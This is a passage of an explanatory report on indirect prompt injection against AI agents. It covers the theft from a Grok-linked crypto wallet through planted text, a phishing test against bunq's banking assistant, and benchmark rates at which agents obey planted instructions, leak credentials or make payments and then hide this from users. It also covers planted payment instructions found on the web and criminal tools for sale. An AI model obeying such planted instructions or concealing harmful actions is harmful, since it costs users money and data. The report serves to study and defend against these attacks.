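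The sources agree on the number of tokens, but their estimates of the loss differ. BeInCrypto puts it at roughly $150,000 but values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives $150,000 to $200,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000.

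Bankr's bot was a confused deputy. It could verify that the order came from Grok's account, but this was poor evidence that anyone entitled to the money wanted to send it. Grok replies to strangers all day, and those strangers can influence what its account posts. Because the bot treated each reply as a payment order, the public could use the wallet.

The wallet's permissions may have been a separate problem. A membership token for Bankr's service reportedly allowed the wallet to make larger or more varied transfers. BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database report that the attacker gave Grok's wallet this token, but CryptoSlate says the attacker found that the wallet already had one. If the attacker did give it the token, a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions without the owner's consent, and making Grok more resistant to prompt injection would not have fixed that.

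Bankr had reason to expect an attack like this. Bankless reports that in March 2025 a user manipulated Grok into sending about 4 ether, another cryptocurrency, from trading fees in Grok's Bankr wallet. Bankr then made its bot ignore Grok, but its developers left this safeguard out when they later rewrote the bot. They added a stricter block after the 2026 theft.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. At the reported prices, that 20% was worth about $30,000 to $40,000. Some reports described it as an informal reward the attacker kept for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group involved with the token, rejected this account. It said the transfer was theft and that the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after community members obtained his personal details.

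The recovery is therefore weak evidence that other victims would get their money back. A careful thief might have stayed anonymous, and no bank could have cancelled the transfer.

A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have stopped the transfer, even after Grok had published the order. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr's documentation already described recipient lists and a read-only mode. Account owners can also stop the bot from acting on replies on X. But these settings are optional, so they do little to protect a wallet that nobody manages.

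This was a real loss, so it is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration that an attacker can use planted text to move money. But the wallet belonged to a chatbot's public account and accepted orders through social media, with no person approving each transfer. Stealing from an ordinary customer's bank account would usually mean getting past several more checks.

### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

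Attackers can also use a bank's own assistant without making it pay anyone. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (April 2026), Vissers and Van hamme describe a test at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Their company, Blue41, sells security for AI systems and had helped bunq find and fix the flaw.

In the test, the attacker sent the customer €0.02 with a planted instruction in the payment description. The customer later opened the bank's app and asked the assistant about recent transactions. The assistant retrieved the list, including the attacker's description, and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

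The assistant moved no money, and the published account describes no attacks on real customers. A theft would have required the customer to believe the message and then hand over their login details or approve something. People have more reason to believe a message inside their bank's app than one in an unexpected email, and this message could mention the customer's real transactions.

The attack was also easy to deliver. Anyone who can pay into an account can usually add a short description, and customers cannot easily refuse the payment. People often publish their account numbers, for example on invoices, so that others can pay them. Banks designed the description field for notes such as "rent for May", and it became a security problem only when they gave the text to a language model.

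bunq already had filters for planted instructions, but they missed this one because the description did not look dangerous by itself. Vissers and Van hamme discussed several changes with the bank, including giving the assistant fewer descriptions and restricting the links it can show. They do not specify which changes bunq made, but report that they checked the fix together and that it worked.

If a planted instruction got through, the assistant might still display a false warning, but restricting links would prevent it from sending the customer to the attacker's site. An assistant that can make transfers would need stronger protection, because the attacker might not have to persuade the customer of anything.

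### Unvetted agents in US bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The report relies largely on unnamed sources and covers two kinds of activity that are easy to confuse.

In most of the cases, customers had given an agent their login details. Most banks' rules require people to log in themselves, so this access is "unauthorised" from the bank's point of view, even though the customer agreed to it and nobody broke into the account. Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases the bank simply had not had a chance to vet the agent.

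Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or do things that did not appear to follow from the customer's instructions. These cases are more worrying, but Mills does not connect them to prompt injection or report that any money was stolen. An agent might have misunderstood its user or made a mistake, or the user might have asked for something that looked strange to the bank.

A bank would have trouble working out which of these had happened, because it can see what an agent does in the account but normally cannot see the user's request or the web pages the agent has read. Investigators would probably need records from the agent's maker or the customer's computer to show that a planted instruction caused a transfer. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard even to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent.

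Mills reported that Morgan Stanley was among the banks trying to contain the risk and had begun blocking outside agents. A spokesperson disputed part of this account, saying the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements could be true if the bank does not count an agent as rogue when a customer has given it access.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi have also restricted agents. Most banks allow, or plan to allow, read-only access. Like a budgeting app, the agent can then see an account but not make payments. This would stop a planted instruction from making the agent transfer money. The agent could still leak balances and transactions if it had a way to send data out, and a fraudster could use those details to impersonate the bank.

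Neither the bunq test nor the reports from US banks confirm that anyone has stolen money from an ordinary bank account through prompt injection. Such a theft may have happened without anyone noticing, since a transfer from the customer's own session can look like one the customer intended. Researchers have found planted payment instructions on live websites, so some people seem to be trying, but the instructions work only if an agent with access to money follows them.

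## How often planted instructions succeed in tests

Researchers measure how often agents obey planted instructions with the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In tests from 2026, rates for individual agents ranged from zero to more than 90%, partly because of real differences between models and partly because researchers counted different things.

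### What counts as a success

Teams could publish very different "attack success rates" for the same model because they define success differently. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to email a private file to a stranger, and the agent opens the mail program, attaches the file and then stops. One team may count this as a success because the agent set out to obey, while another may count it as a failure because the agent never sent the file. A stricter team may require the agent to send the file and also leave this out of its answer to the user.

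Success rates also depend on the attacker. A model may resist a fixed list of old attacks, especially if its maker has trained it on similar ones, but still follow instructions planted by a person who can see which attempts fail and try others.

AgentDojo, released in 2024, was an early standard test of this kind. It gives an agent everyday jobs in simulated accounts and plants instructions in the material the agent reads. In its banking tasks, the agent might have to pay a bill while the attacker tries to make it send money elsewhere. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) count 629 tasks in AgentDojo. Fixed tests like this go out of date quickly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that newer attacks have easily beaten defences that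 once held attackers to a 0% success rate, so they paid people to invent new attacks.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks, with support from AI companies and from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

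Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through an ordinary task and let the participant write part of what it would read next. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The harmful action was always closely related to the agent's task, so the results may not apply to attacks that ask for something completely unrelated.

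Participants could try as often as they liked and asked for a verdict only when they thought an attempt had worked. They requested 67,634 verdicts. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of about 3.2%. Dividing the same successes by only the judged attempts would have given 12.8%.

The success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that count towards these rates (the other four came from a trial round). Despite Opus 4.5's low rate, they found a working attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or about a third.

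The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. These rates were higher than before because the organisers had left out the failed attempts, which shows how much a success rate depends on the attacks included.

The reruns also showed that attacks that beat strong models are the most worrying, because they often work on other models too. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who manages to beat the hardest target may therefore need little extra effort to beat most of the others.

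### Results by type of agent

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as mail and shopping services, at 4.82% across 18 scenarios. The rate was 3.13% for agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard (eight scenarios) and 2.51% for coding agents (15 scenarios).

The order differs between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often in the screen tasks (16.2%). Attacks on Opus 4.5 also succeeded more often there (1.1%) than in the tool tasks (0.6%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from records of real coding sessions, may resemble companies' safety training material. If so, the low coding rate is partly due to the models' familiarity with such scenarios, and a coding agent in an unusual project might do worse.

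### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model then scored the answer for any sign of the attack. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its answer gave no sign of it, which gives an overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions went unmentioned in this way. Its overall rate of 0.5% therefore leaves out perhaps three times as many cases, in which it did what the attacker wanted but gave some sign of it afterwards.

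Those cases also matter to someone worried about theft. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, the stranger has it even if the agent mentions this afterward, although the user may notice in time to change it.

Models that are easier to attack are not always better at hiding the attack. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, but when it did carry out the harmful action, it passed the check on its answer slightly more often (37.8% against 33.2%).

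### Does a cleverer model resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time.

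Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on those questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the success rate was higher for smaller models, rising from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The maker's training seems to matter more than general ability, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable agent is the safest.

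### How much the attackers knew

Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. A thief who plants text on a website normally doesn't know what the user has asked, what the agent has done or which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an "upper bound" on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of attacks in real life.

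Calling these rates an upper bound is a little too reassuring, because they are averages over all participants, including beginners. A few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately, and a patient expert could do better than the average. Participants also couldn't adapt their text during a conversation, as some real attackers can. They were writing to win a prize, so their attacks may not look much like the instructions planted on real websites.

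### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At the 0.5% rate of Opus 4.5, 100 independent tries give

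$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

or a 39% chance. At the 8.5% rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten tries are enough for a 59% chance. To have an even chance, the attacker needs eight tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Opus 4.5. That is a real difference, but sending 139 emails is not much work.

The tries are almost certainly not independent, though, because some situations are harder to attack than others. For example, attacks might succeed 1% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. The average success rate would still be 0.5%, but an attacker who picked one target at random and tried 100 times would have only a 32% chance of succeeding.

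Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 show the same effect in a real model. They appear in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanies the model. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers got through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. The formula would predict 98% after only 20 attempts and near certainty after 200. Repetition therefore helped attackers a lot, but much less than it would if attempts were independent, and some targets apparently resisted all 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

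The formula can err in the other direction when an attacker has many victims. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the model each had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Once someone has found a text that beats Opus 4.5, their chance of success against another user in the same situation may therefore be closer to one in two than to 0.5%. Finding the first working text is the hardest part, and the attacker doesn't have to repeat it until the maker changes the model or blocks the text.

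### From small favours to leaked keys

The competition's rates look low compared with those on II-Bench, a set of 444 tests published in August in *Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). The tests cover agents that operate a computer, and are based on the idea that agents and users are good at spotting drastic requests, such as emptying a bank account, but bad at spotting modest ones.

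In these tests, a user wants to install some software and sends the agent to a forum, file-sharing site or chat service for guidance. An attacker has planted a request there, presented as part of the job. In the mildest cases, the attacker asks the agent to subscribe to a post or star a stranger's project. In others, the attacker asks it to publish files from the user's computer, starting with ordinary documents, then files with account credentials and personal contacts, and finally system files that control who can log in. The attacker may also ask it to download or install software, first from trusted sources and then from the attacker's own.

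Each attack appeared with a loose request that gave only the user's goal, and with a specific one that also gave the steps.

| Model running the agent | Success with a loose request | Success with a specific request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 82.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.4% | 45.9% |
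| GLM-5V Turbo | 57.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.8% | 36.9% |

Overall, 59% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5.1, but even that was far higher than the rate against any model in the competition, which also included GPT-5.1.

Much of the gap comes from the tests' rules. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent shows that it intends to comply, even if it never finishes, and they don't require concealment. They also start the agent on the page with the planted text, so it can't miss the attack by going somewhere else. The user has sent the agent to that page for instructions, so, as with the shared to-do list, it is supposed to follow some of what it finds there. This probably explains why specific requests helped, since an agent that already knows the steps has less reason to accept new ones.

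The more harmful types of attack were also the more successful. Agents went along with 31.2% of the requests to visit pages or interact with posts, 61.2% of those to send files and 63.2% of those to download or install something. One possible reason is that installing an extra package looks more like part of installing software than starring a project does. Some weaker models may also have lacked the skill to complete the social tasks. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attacks by severity but report results only by type, so it is unclear whether agents protected login keys better than ordinary documents. They call all of these threats "low-harm", which understates the harm of publishing someone's credentials.

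In a further experiment, four of the agents could stop and ask a simulated user, a language model playing a novice, whether to go ahead. Attacks succeeded more often with this option in all eight comparisons, by 7.8 percentage points on average. With GPT-5.1 on the forum, the rate doubled from 21.2% to 42.4%. The simulated user approved between 54.5% and 83.3% of the requests, and three real non-experts who saw the same questions approved between 68.5% and 77.1%. Approval gave agents permission to take suspicious steps they might have dropped on their own.

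The approval rates are more convincing than the increase. Three of the eight increases were only about 3 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose agents and sites on which attacks had done relatively badly, and cases picked for low scores tend to score higher when retested. Three people are also a small sample, but if users approve most harmful requests of this kind, asking them will stop only a minority of those requests.

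### Always-on personal agents

OpenClaw and similar assistants run continuously on the user's own computer, with standing access to files, credentials and messages. In June 2026, Niu and colleagues published 406 tests of three such systems: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, which separates some of its processes, and SeClaw, a version with many added defences. They ran each system with five models. The tests used the real agent software in a sealed environment, with only the Google accounts simulated. The researchers put uniquely marked fake credentials on the machine, then searched nine places for leaks, including outgoing messages and log files.

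Overall, attacks succeeded between 20.2% and 69.7% of the time. Those totals also cover malicious add-ons, altered settings and secrets that leak during a legitimate request, so they are not success rates for prompt injection alone. Malicious plug-ins, for example, worked every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model, because they run as ordinary programs and never pass through the model, which therefore can't refuse them. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load them.

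In 100 of the 406 tests, the attacker planted an instruction in a file, email or document that the user had asked the agent to read. The instruction might reverse a decision recorded in the document or change a detail of the action the user wanted. In one group of these tests, the attacker also tried to steal credentials.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% |
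| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% |

Opus 4.6 was the hardest model to mislead on all three systems, but it still followed about one in six planted instructions on OpenClaw. SeClaw's defences more than halved the rate at which GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions, but did not lower it for the Claude and Gemini models. Rates reported only by model or only by system would not show this difference.

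The 146 tests of leaked secrets come closest to measuring severity. Niu and colleagues gave more weight to database passwords and cloud access keys than to less powerful credentials, and scored each test from 0, when everything leaked, to 1, when nothing did. Moving Opus 4.6 from OpenClaw to SeClaw raised the rate of successful attacks from 8.2% to 17.1%, but the average score improved from 0.67 to 0.94, so the weighted share of secrets that leaked fell from 33% to 6%. SeClaw is therefore the better choice here for a user who cares about what leaks, despite its higher success rate for attacks.

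### Newer models

The models in these studies are no longer the best available, and the newer system cards show lower attack success rates. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, reports that adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. An adaptive attack changes in response to the model's defences. The testers made 200 attempts in each scenario. A single attempt against Opus 5, which followed in July, succeeded 0.2% of the time on the benchmark that Schneier quoted.

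These numbers can be safely compared only between models that faced the same attacks under the same rules, such as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. The 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in June is more likely to reflect a harder test than a decline in the resistance of Anthropic's models.

Results for the same model can differ between tests. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In the same summary, the company described the model's overall vulnerability to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Its scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of two earlier models.

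The type of agent can matter more than the model's generation. No coding attack succeeded against Opus 4.6, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. An excellent score against coding attacks is therefore of little use in choosing an agent to shop or handle email in a browser.

The June figures already describe an older model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, described in its *System Card* (2026), in September and a further version, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in November. Anthropic's results also can't be used to estimate those of OpenAI's or Google's current models, because results in the competition differed much more between makers than between Anthropic's largest and smallest models.

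## Attacks found outside the laboratory

In laboratory tests, researchers make sure the agent reads the planted instruction. On the open web, a successful attack has four stages: someone places an instruction on a page, an agent reads the page, the agent obeys, and a person loses something. Most reports of attacks "in the wild" are evidence only of the first stage. For example, an instruction to buy an overpriced kettle might stay on a shop's website for years without a shopping agent opening the page. An agent that opens the page may ignore the instruction, and one that obeys may have no card to pay with.

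### Google's search of archived pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages.

Most pages that contained typical injection phrases were research papers, security blogs and other texts about prompt injection, so Google filtered the pages in three steps. A program first picked out pages with common injection phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of the suspicious text and check whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

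Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone of voice. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Another group tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed two kinds as malicious, instructions to steal data and instructions to destroy it.

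The attempts at theft were few and crude. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some pages contained instructions for AI systems to collect credentials and email them to a given address. The example Google published looked like a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. It also thought the destructive instructions, such as one to delete all the user's files, were unlikely to work.

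The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* calls this a "sharp uptick", but Google gave no counts. The increase could be from 25 pages to 33, which one person could cause, or from 2,500 to 3,300. The category also combines theft with destruction, so the figure doesn't show that attempts at theft increased.

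### One page in 124,000

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. The researchers checked the matches, labelling near-identical ones as a group, and found that fewer than half (12,075 of 27,860) were really instructions to an AI system. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

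The study's headline totals are higher, at 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, because they include results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched these specifically for injection phrases, so the extra cases help show what people plant but can't be used to estimate how common it is. Dividing 11,722 by 1.2 billion therefore slightly overstates the rate, at about one page in 100,000.

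An instruction could have more than one purpose, so the categories in this table overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
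| Obtaining confidential data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions are meant to make a model produce nonsense, such as strings of random numbers. They mainly target programs that copy website content in bulk, a practice many site owners resent. Of the 13 attempts to obtain data, nine were aimed at the model's system prompt and four at other secrets. None of the study's categories covers payments.

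In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written about 81% of the instructions. Visitors had added fewer than 2%, for example in comments, although the attack on Comet through Reddit worked that way. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained instructions then. This makes the instructions look more like permanent notices than fraud campaigns, which tend to move once someone discovers them.

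The 13 attempts to obtain data were on ten pages. Even if all ten came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter such a page about every 330 years, and a million of these agents would together encounter about eight a day.

Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of prompt injection on the 10,000 most popular sites, which should make encounters rarer because agents don't open pages at random. But an attacker can promote a page in search results for the exact problem an agent is likely to look up.

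### Whether models obey what is already online

To test what happens when a model reads these pages, the same researchers chose 100 of the instructions, each on a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read all the answers.

The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text had the highest rate of any combination of model group and format, at 8%. Plain text was riskier because it removed clues that a passage was not meant for human readers. Proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed the instruction in five of 800 trials.

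The low rates for the fuller formats are partly misleading because some pages were too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable answer in 20% to 26% of trials with the two longest formats. The models didn't obey the planted instruction in those trials, but that isn't evidence that they resisted it. In six other cases, a model recognised the planted instruction and still followed it, for example by switching to German.

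These trials measure only whether a model follows the instructions when it writes a summary. Khodayari and colleagues didn't give the models tools, so the results don't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment. A model that prints random numbers on request might still refuse to reveal a password. On the other hand, most of the instructions were fixed text that apparently wasn't tailored to a particular agent. In Gray Swan's competition, where people could revise their attacks, success rates reached 8.5% against much stronger models.

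### Instructions to pay

Security companies have found planted instructions telling AI agents to make payments, mostly by looking for suspicious websites rather than by sampling the web. Their reports are therefore useful for learning what attackers want, but not for estimating how many attacks there are.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes four injected instructions for AI agents: to subscribe to a paid software plan, make a donation, buy running shoes, and send $5,000 to someone's account. Unit 42 rates all four as high severity, but the ratings reflect the attacker's intent and don't mean that any agent paid.

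In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad-review system to approve it. If one had worked, the victims would have been people who bought the glasses, whether or not they used an AI agent. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system.

In April, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a collection of live examples. One was an instruction for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Some press accounts credit Google with this discovery because Google published its own report the same week, but that report doesn't mention PayPal. Help Net Security correctly attributes the discovery to Forcepoint. Unit 42 had already described the same instruction, from the same website,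 in March.

The exact sum and payment details don't show that the author meant the instruction for immediate use, although Sewani argues that they do. A prankster can name an exact sum as easily as a thief can, and someone who hoped to go unnoticed would probably ask for less than $5,000. The collection also contains no example of an agent carrying out an instruction, though Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes". Some of the ten would have done little harm even if carried out, including one meant to fill AI summaries with the word "cows".

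In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a scam website that appears to have been built to make money. It imitated software documentation and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. A programmer might not question such a small charge. The site offered the same bogus licence to human visitors, so its owner could profit without fooling any agents.

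Zscaler tested the site on its own agent, which could browse and make simulated payments with no spending limit. Four of the 26 models it tested made a payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler describes its findings as "measurable real-world impact", although the website was the only real-world part of the test.

The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the licence fee and may have come from earlier scams. The site also accepted cards. Card payments don't appear in public records as cryptocurrency transfers do, so an agent could have paid by card without Zscaler knowing, though there is no evidence that one did.

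*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) correctly reports that the payments took place in Zscaler's own tests. But an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses" and treats the harm as having already happened. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from this database would include a loss that Zscaler never reported.

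The companies' reports also overlap. Zscaler connected the $3 scam to a GitHub account whose ten projects linked to similar websites, including the running-shoes site from Unit 42's report. Adding up the cases from Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler would therefore overstate the number of separate attackers.

It is hard to tell whether the attackers are organised. Sewani thinks they are, because the same wording appears on several websites, but this is weak evidence because website owners often copy jokes and legal notices from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions, but no evidence of coordination.

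### Injection tools for sale

In August 2026, news outlets reported that criminals were building tools for prompt injection, for example in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The primary source is *Notes from Underground*, Proofpoint's study of closed criminal forums. Tarre (2026) had covered the study on 30 July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*.

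Proofpoint, which sells email security, found advertisements for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Some of the examples tried to make an agent upload financial data or look for passwords in the user's files. Sellers were also discussing how to put instructions in online advertisements, which could reach agents on websites that the attacker doesn't control.

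The calendar tool is the most worrying of these. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, and an assistant may then read it while summarising the day's meetings. In its PleaseFix demonstration, Zenity used a calendar invitation to get into a 1Password vault.

An advertisement for a tool shows an even earlier stage of an attack than a planted instruction does. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs. It hadn't seen criminals use such emails regularly or on a large scale. It doesn't report how many people had bought the tools, and sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate. Still, a working tool would let people with little technical skill try these attacks, and the price wouldn't deter many fraudsters.

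### What the web searches miss

The Google study and the Khodayari study both rely on Common Crawl, so they miss many of the same pages. The archive leaves out pages that require a login and sites that block its crawler, which excludes most social media. The theft from Grok's Bankr wallet began with a post on X, so both studies would probably have missed it. Google plans a separate study of social media.

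Private material is a bigger gap, because no public archive contains people's email, calendars or shared documents. Many of the most damaging demonstrations used such material. EchoLeak started with an email, the attack on Notion's agent with a PDF, and the test at bunq with the description of a two-cent payment. An attacker who wants a particular company's files also has little reason to put the instruction on a public page, where researchers might find it.

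Even on the pages they cover, the searches find mainly the cruder attacks. Both start from well-known phrases, so they are best at finding attacks that copy those phrases. They can miss unusual wording and false-data attacks, which may contain no command. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search may also miss other languages and instructions inside images. Websites can also show an AI agent something different from what they show an archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. Google's finding that attempts at theft were crude may be partly due to how it searched.

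None of these studies measures how often agents read the planted instructions. The companies that run the agents are best placed to know, because they can check their records to see which pages an agent opened and what it did next. OpenAI has said which kinds of real attack are most effective, so it evidently sees some of this activity, but counts of attempts and successes from several companies would be far more informative.

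### Why there are so few confirmed victims

None of these searches found anyone who had lost money or data, possibly because few criminals have tried these attacks. Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little incentive to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google says that injection used to seem difficult and exotic, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Fraudsters who already succeed with fake invoices also have no obvious reason to spend weeks learning to fool a shopping agent that few people use.

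Another explanation is that criminals try, but the agents don't obey. The low rates in the summary trials support this, as does the refusal of 22 of Zscaler's 26 models to pay. But resistance can't be the whole explanation, because models have had few chances to resist theft on public pages. The same web search found only 13 attempts to obtain data.

The third possibility is that attacks succeed unnoticed, because the agent conceals them or a misdirected transfer looks normal to the bank. Companies that discover a leak may also keep quiet about it. This explanation is hard to test, because all three explanations are consistent with the lack of reported victims.

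Unnoticed attacks are more plausible for stolen data than for stolen money. People generally notice when $5,000 leaves their account, though a $3 charge is easier to overlook. If large thefts were happening often, some victims would complain to their bank and some of those cases would reach the press. Someone whose agent has leaked a document may never find out, or may learn only that a criminal has it and blame an ordinary data breach.

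Few serious attacks have been attempted on public websites, which is probably the main reason there are few victims there. For email and private documents, there is too little evidence to choose between the three explanations. The web evidence is also getting old. Google's latest snapshot is from February 2026 and the Khodayari study's is from October 2025, months before the sale of the tools that Proofpoint found. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for a thief and criminals can use AI to prepare attacks more cheaply.

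## Defences and what they cost

Some defences make the model harder to fool, and others limit what a fooled agent can do. Both kinds can interfere with legitimate work, so researchers usually report both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Training the model to rank instructions

A model that gives a web page less authority than its user should ignore many planted instructions. This approach is called the instruction hierarchy, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI's current version puts the company's own rules at the top and tool results at the bottom, in much the same order as the ranking Chu describes.

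Guo and colleagues define the ranking with sets. Let $R_0$ contain every possible response, and let $S_i$ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, counting down from the top. The model should narrow its options one rank at a time:

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i, \quad \text{or } R_{i-1} \text{ again if no response would be left}$$

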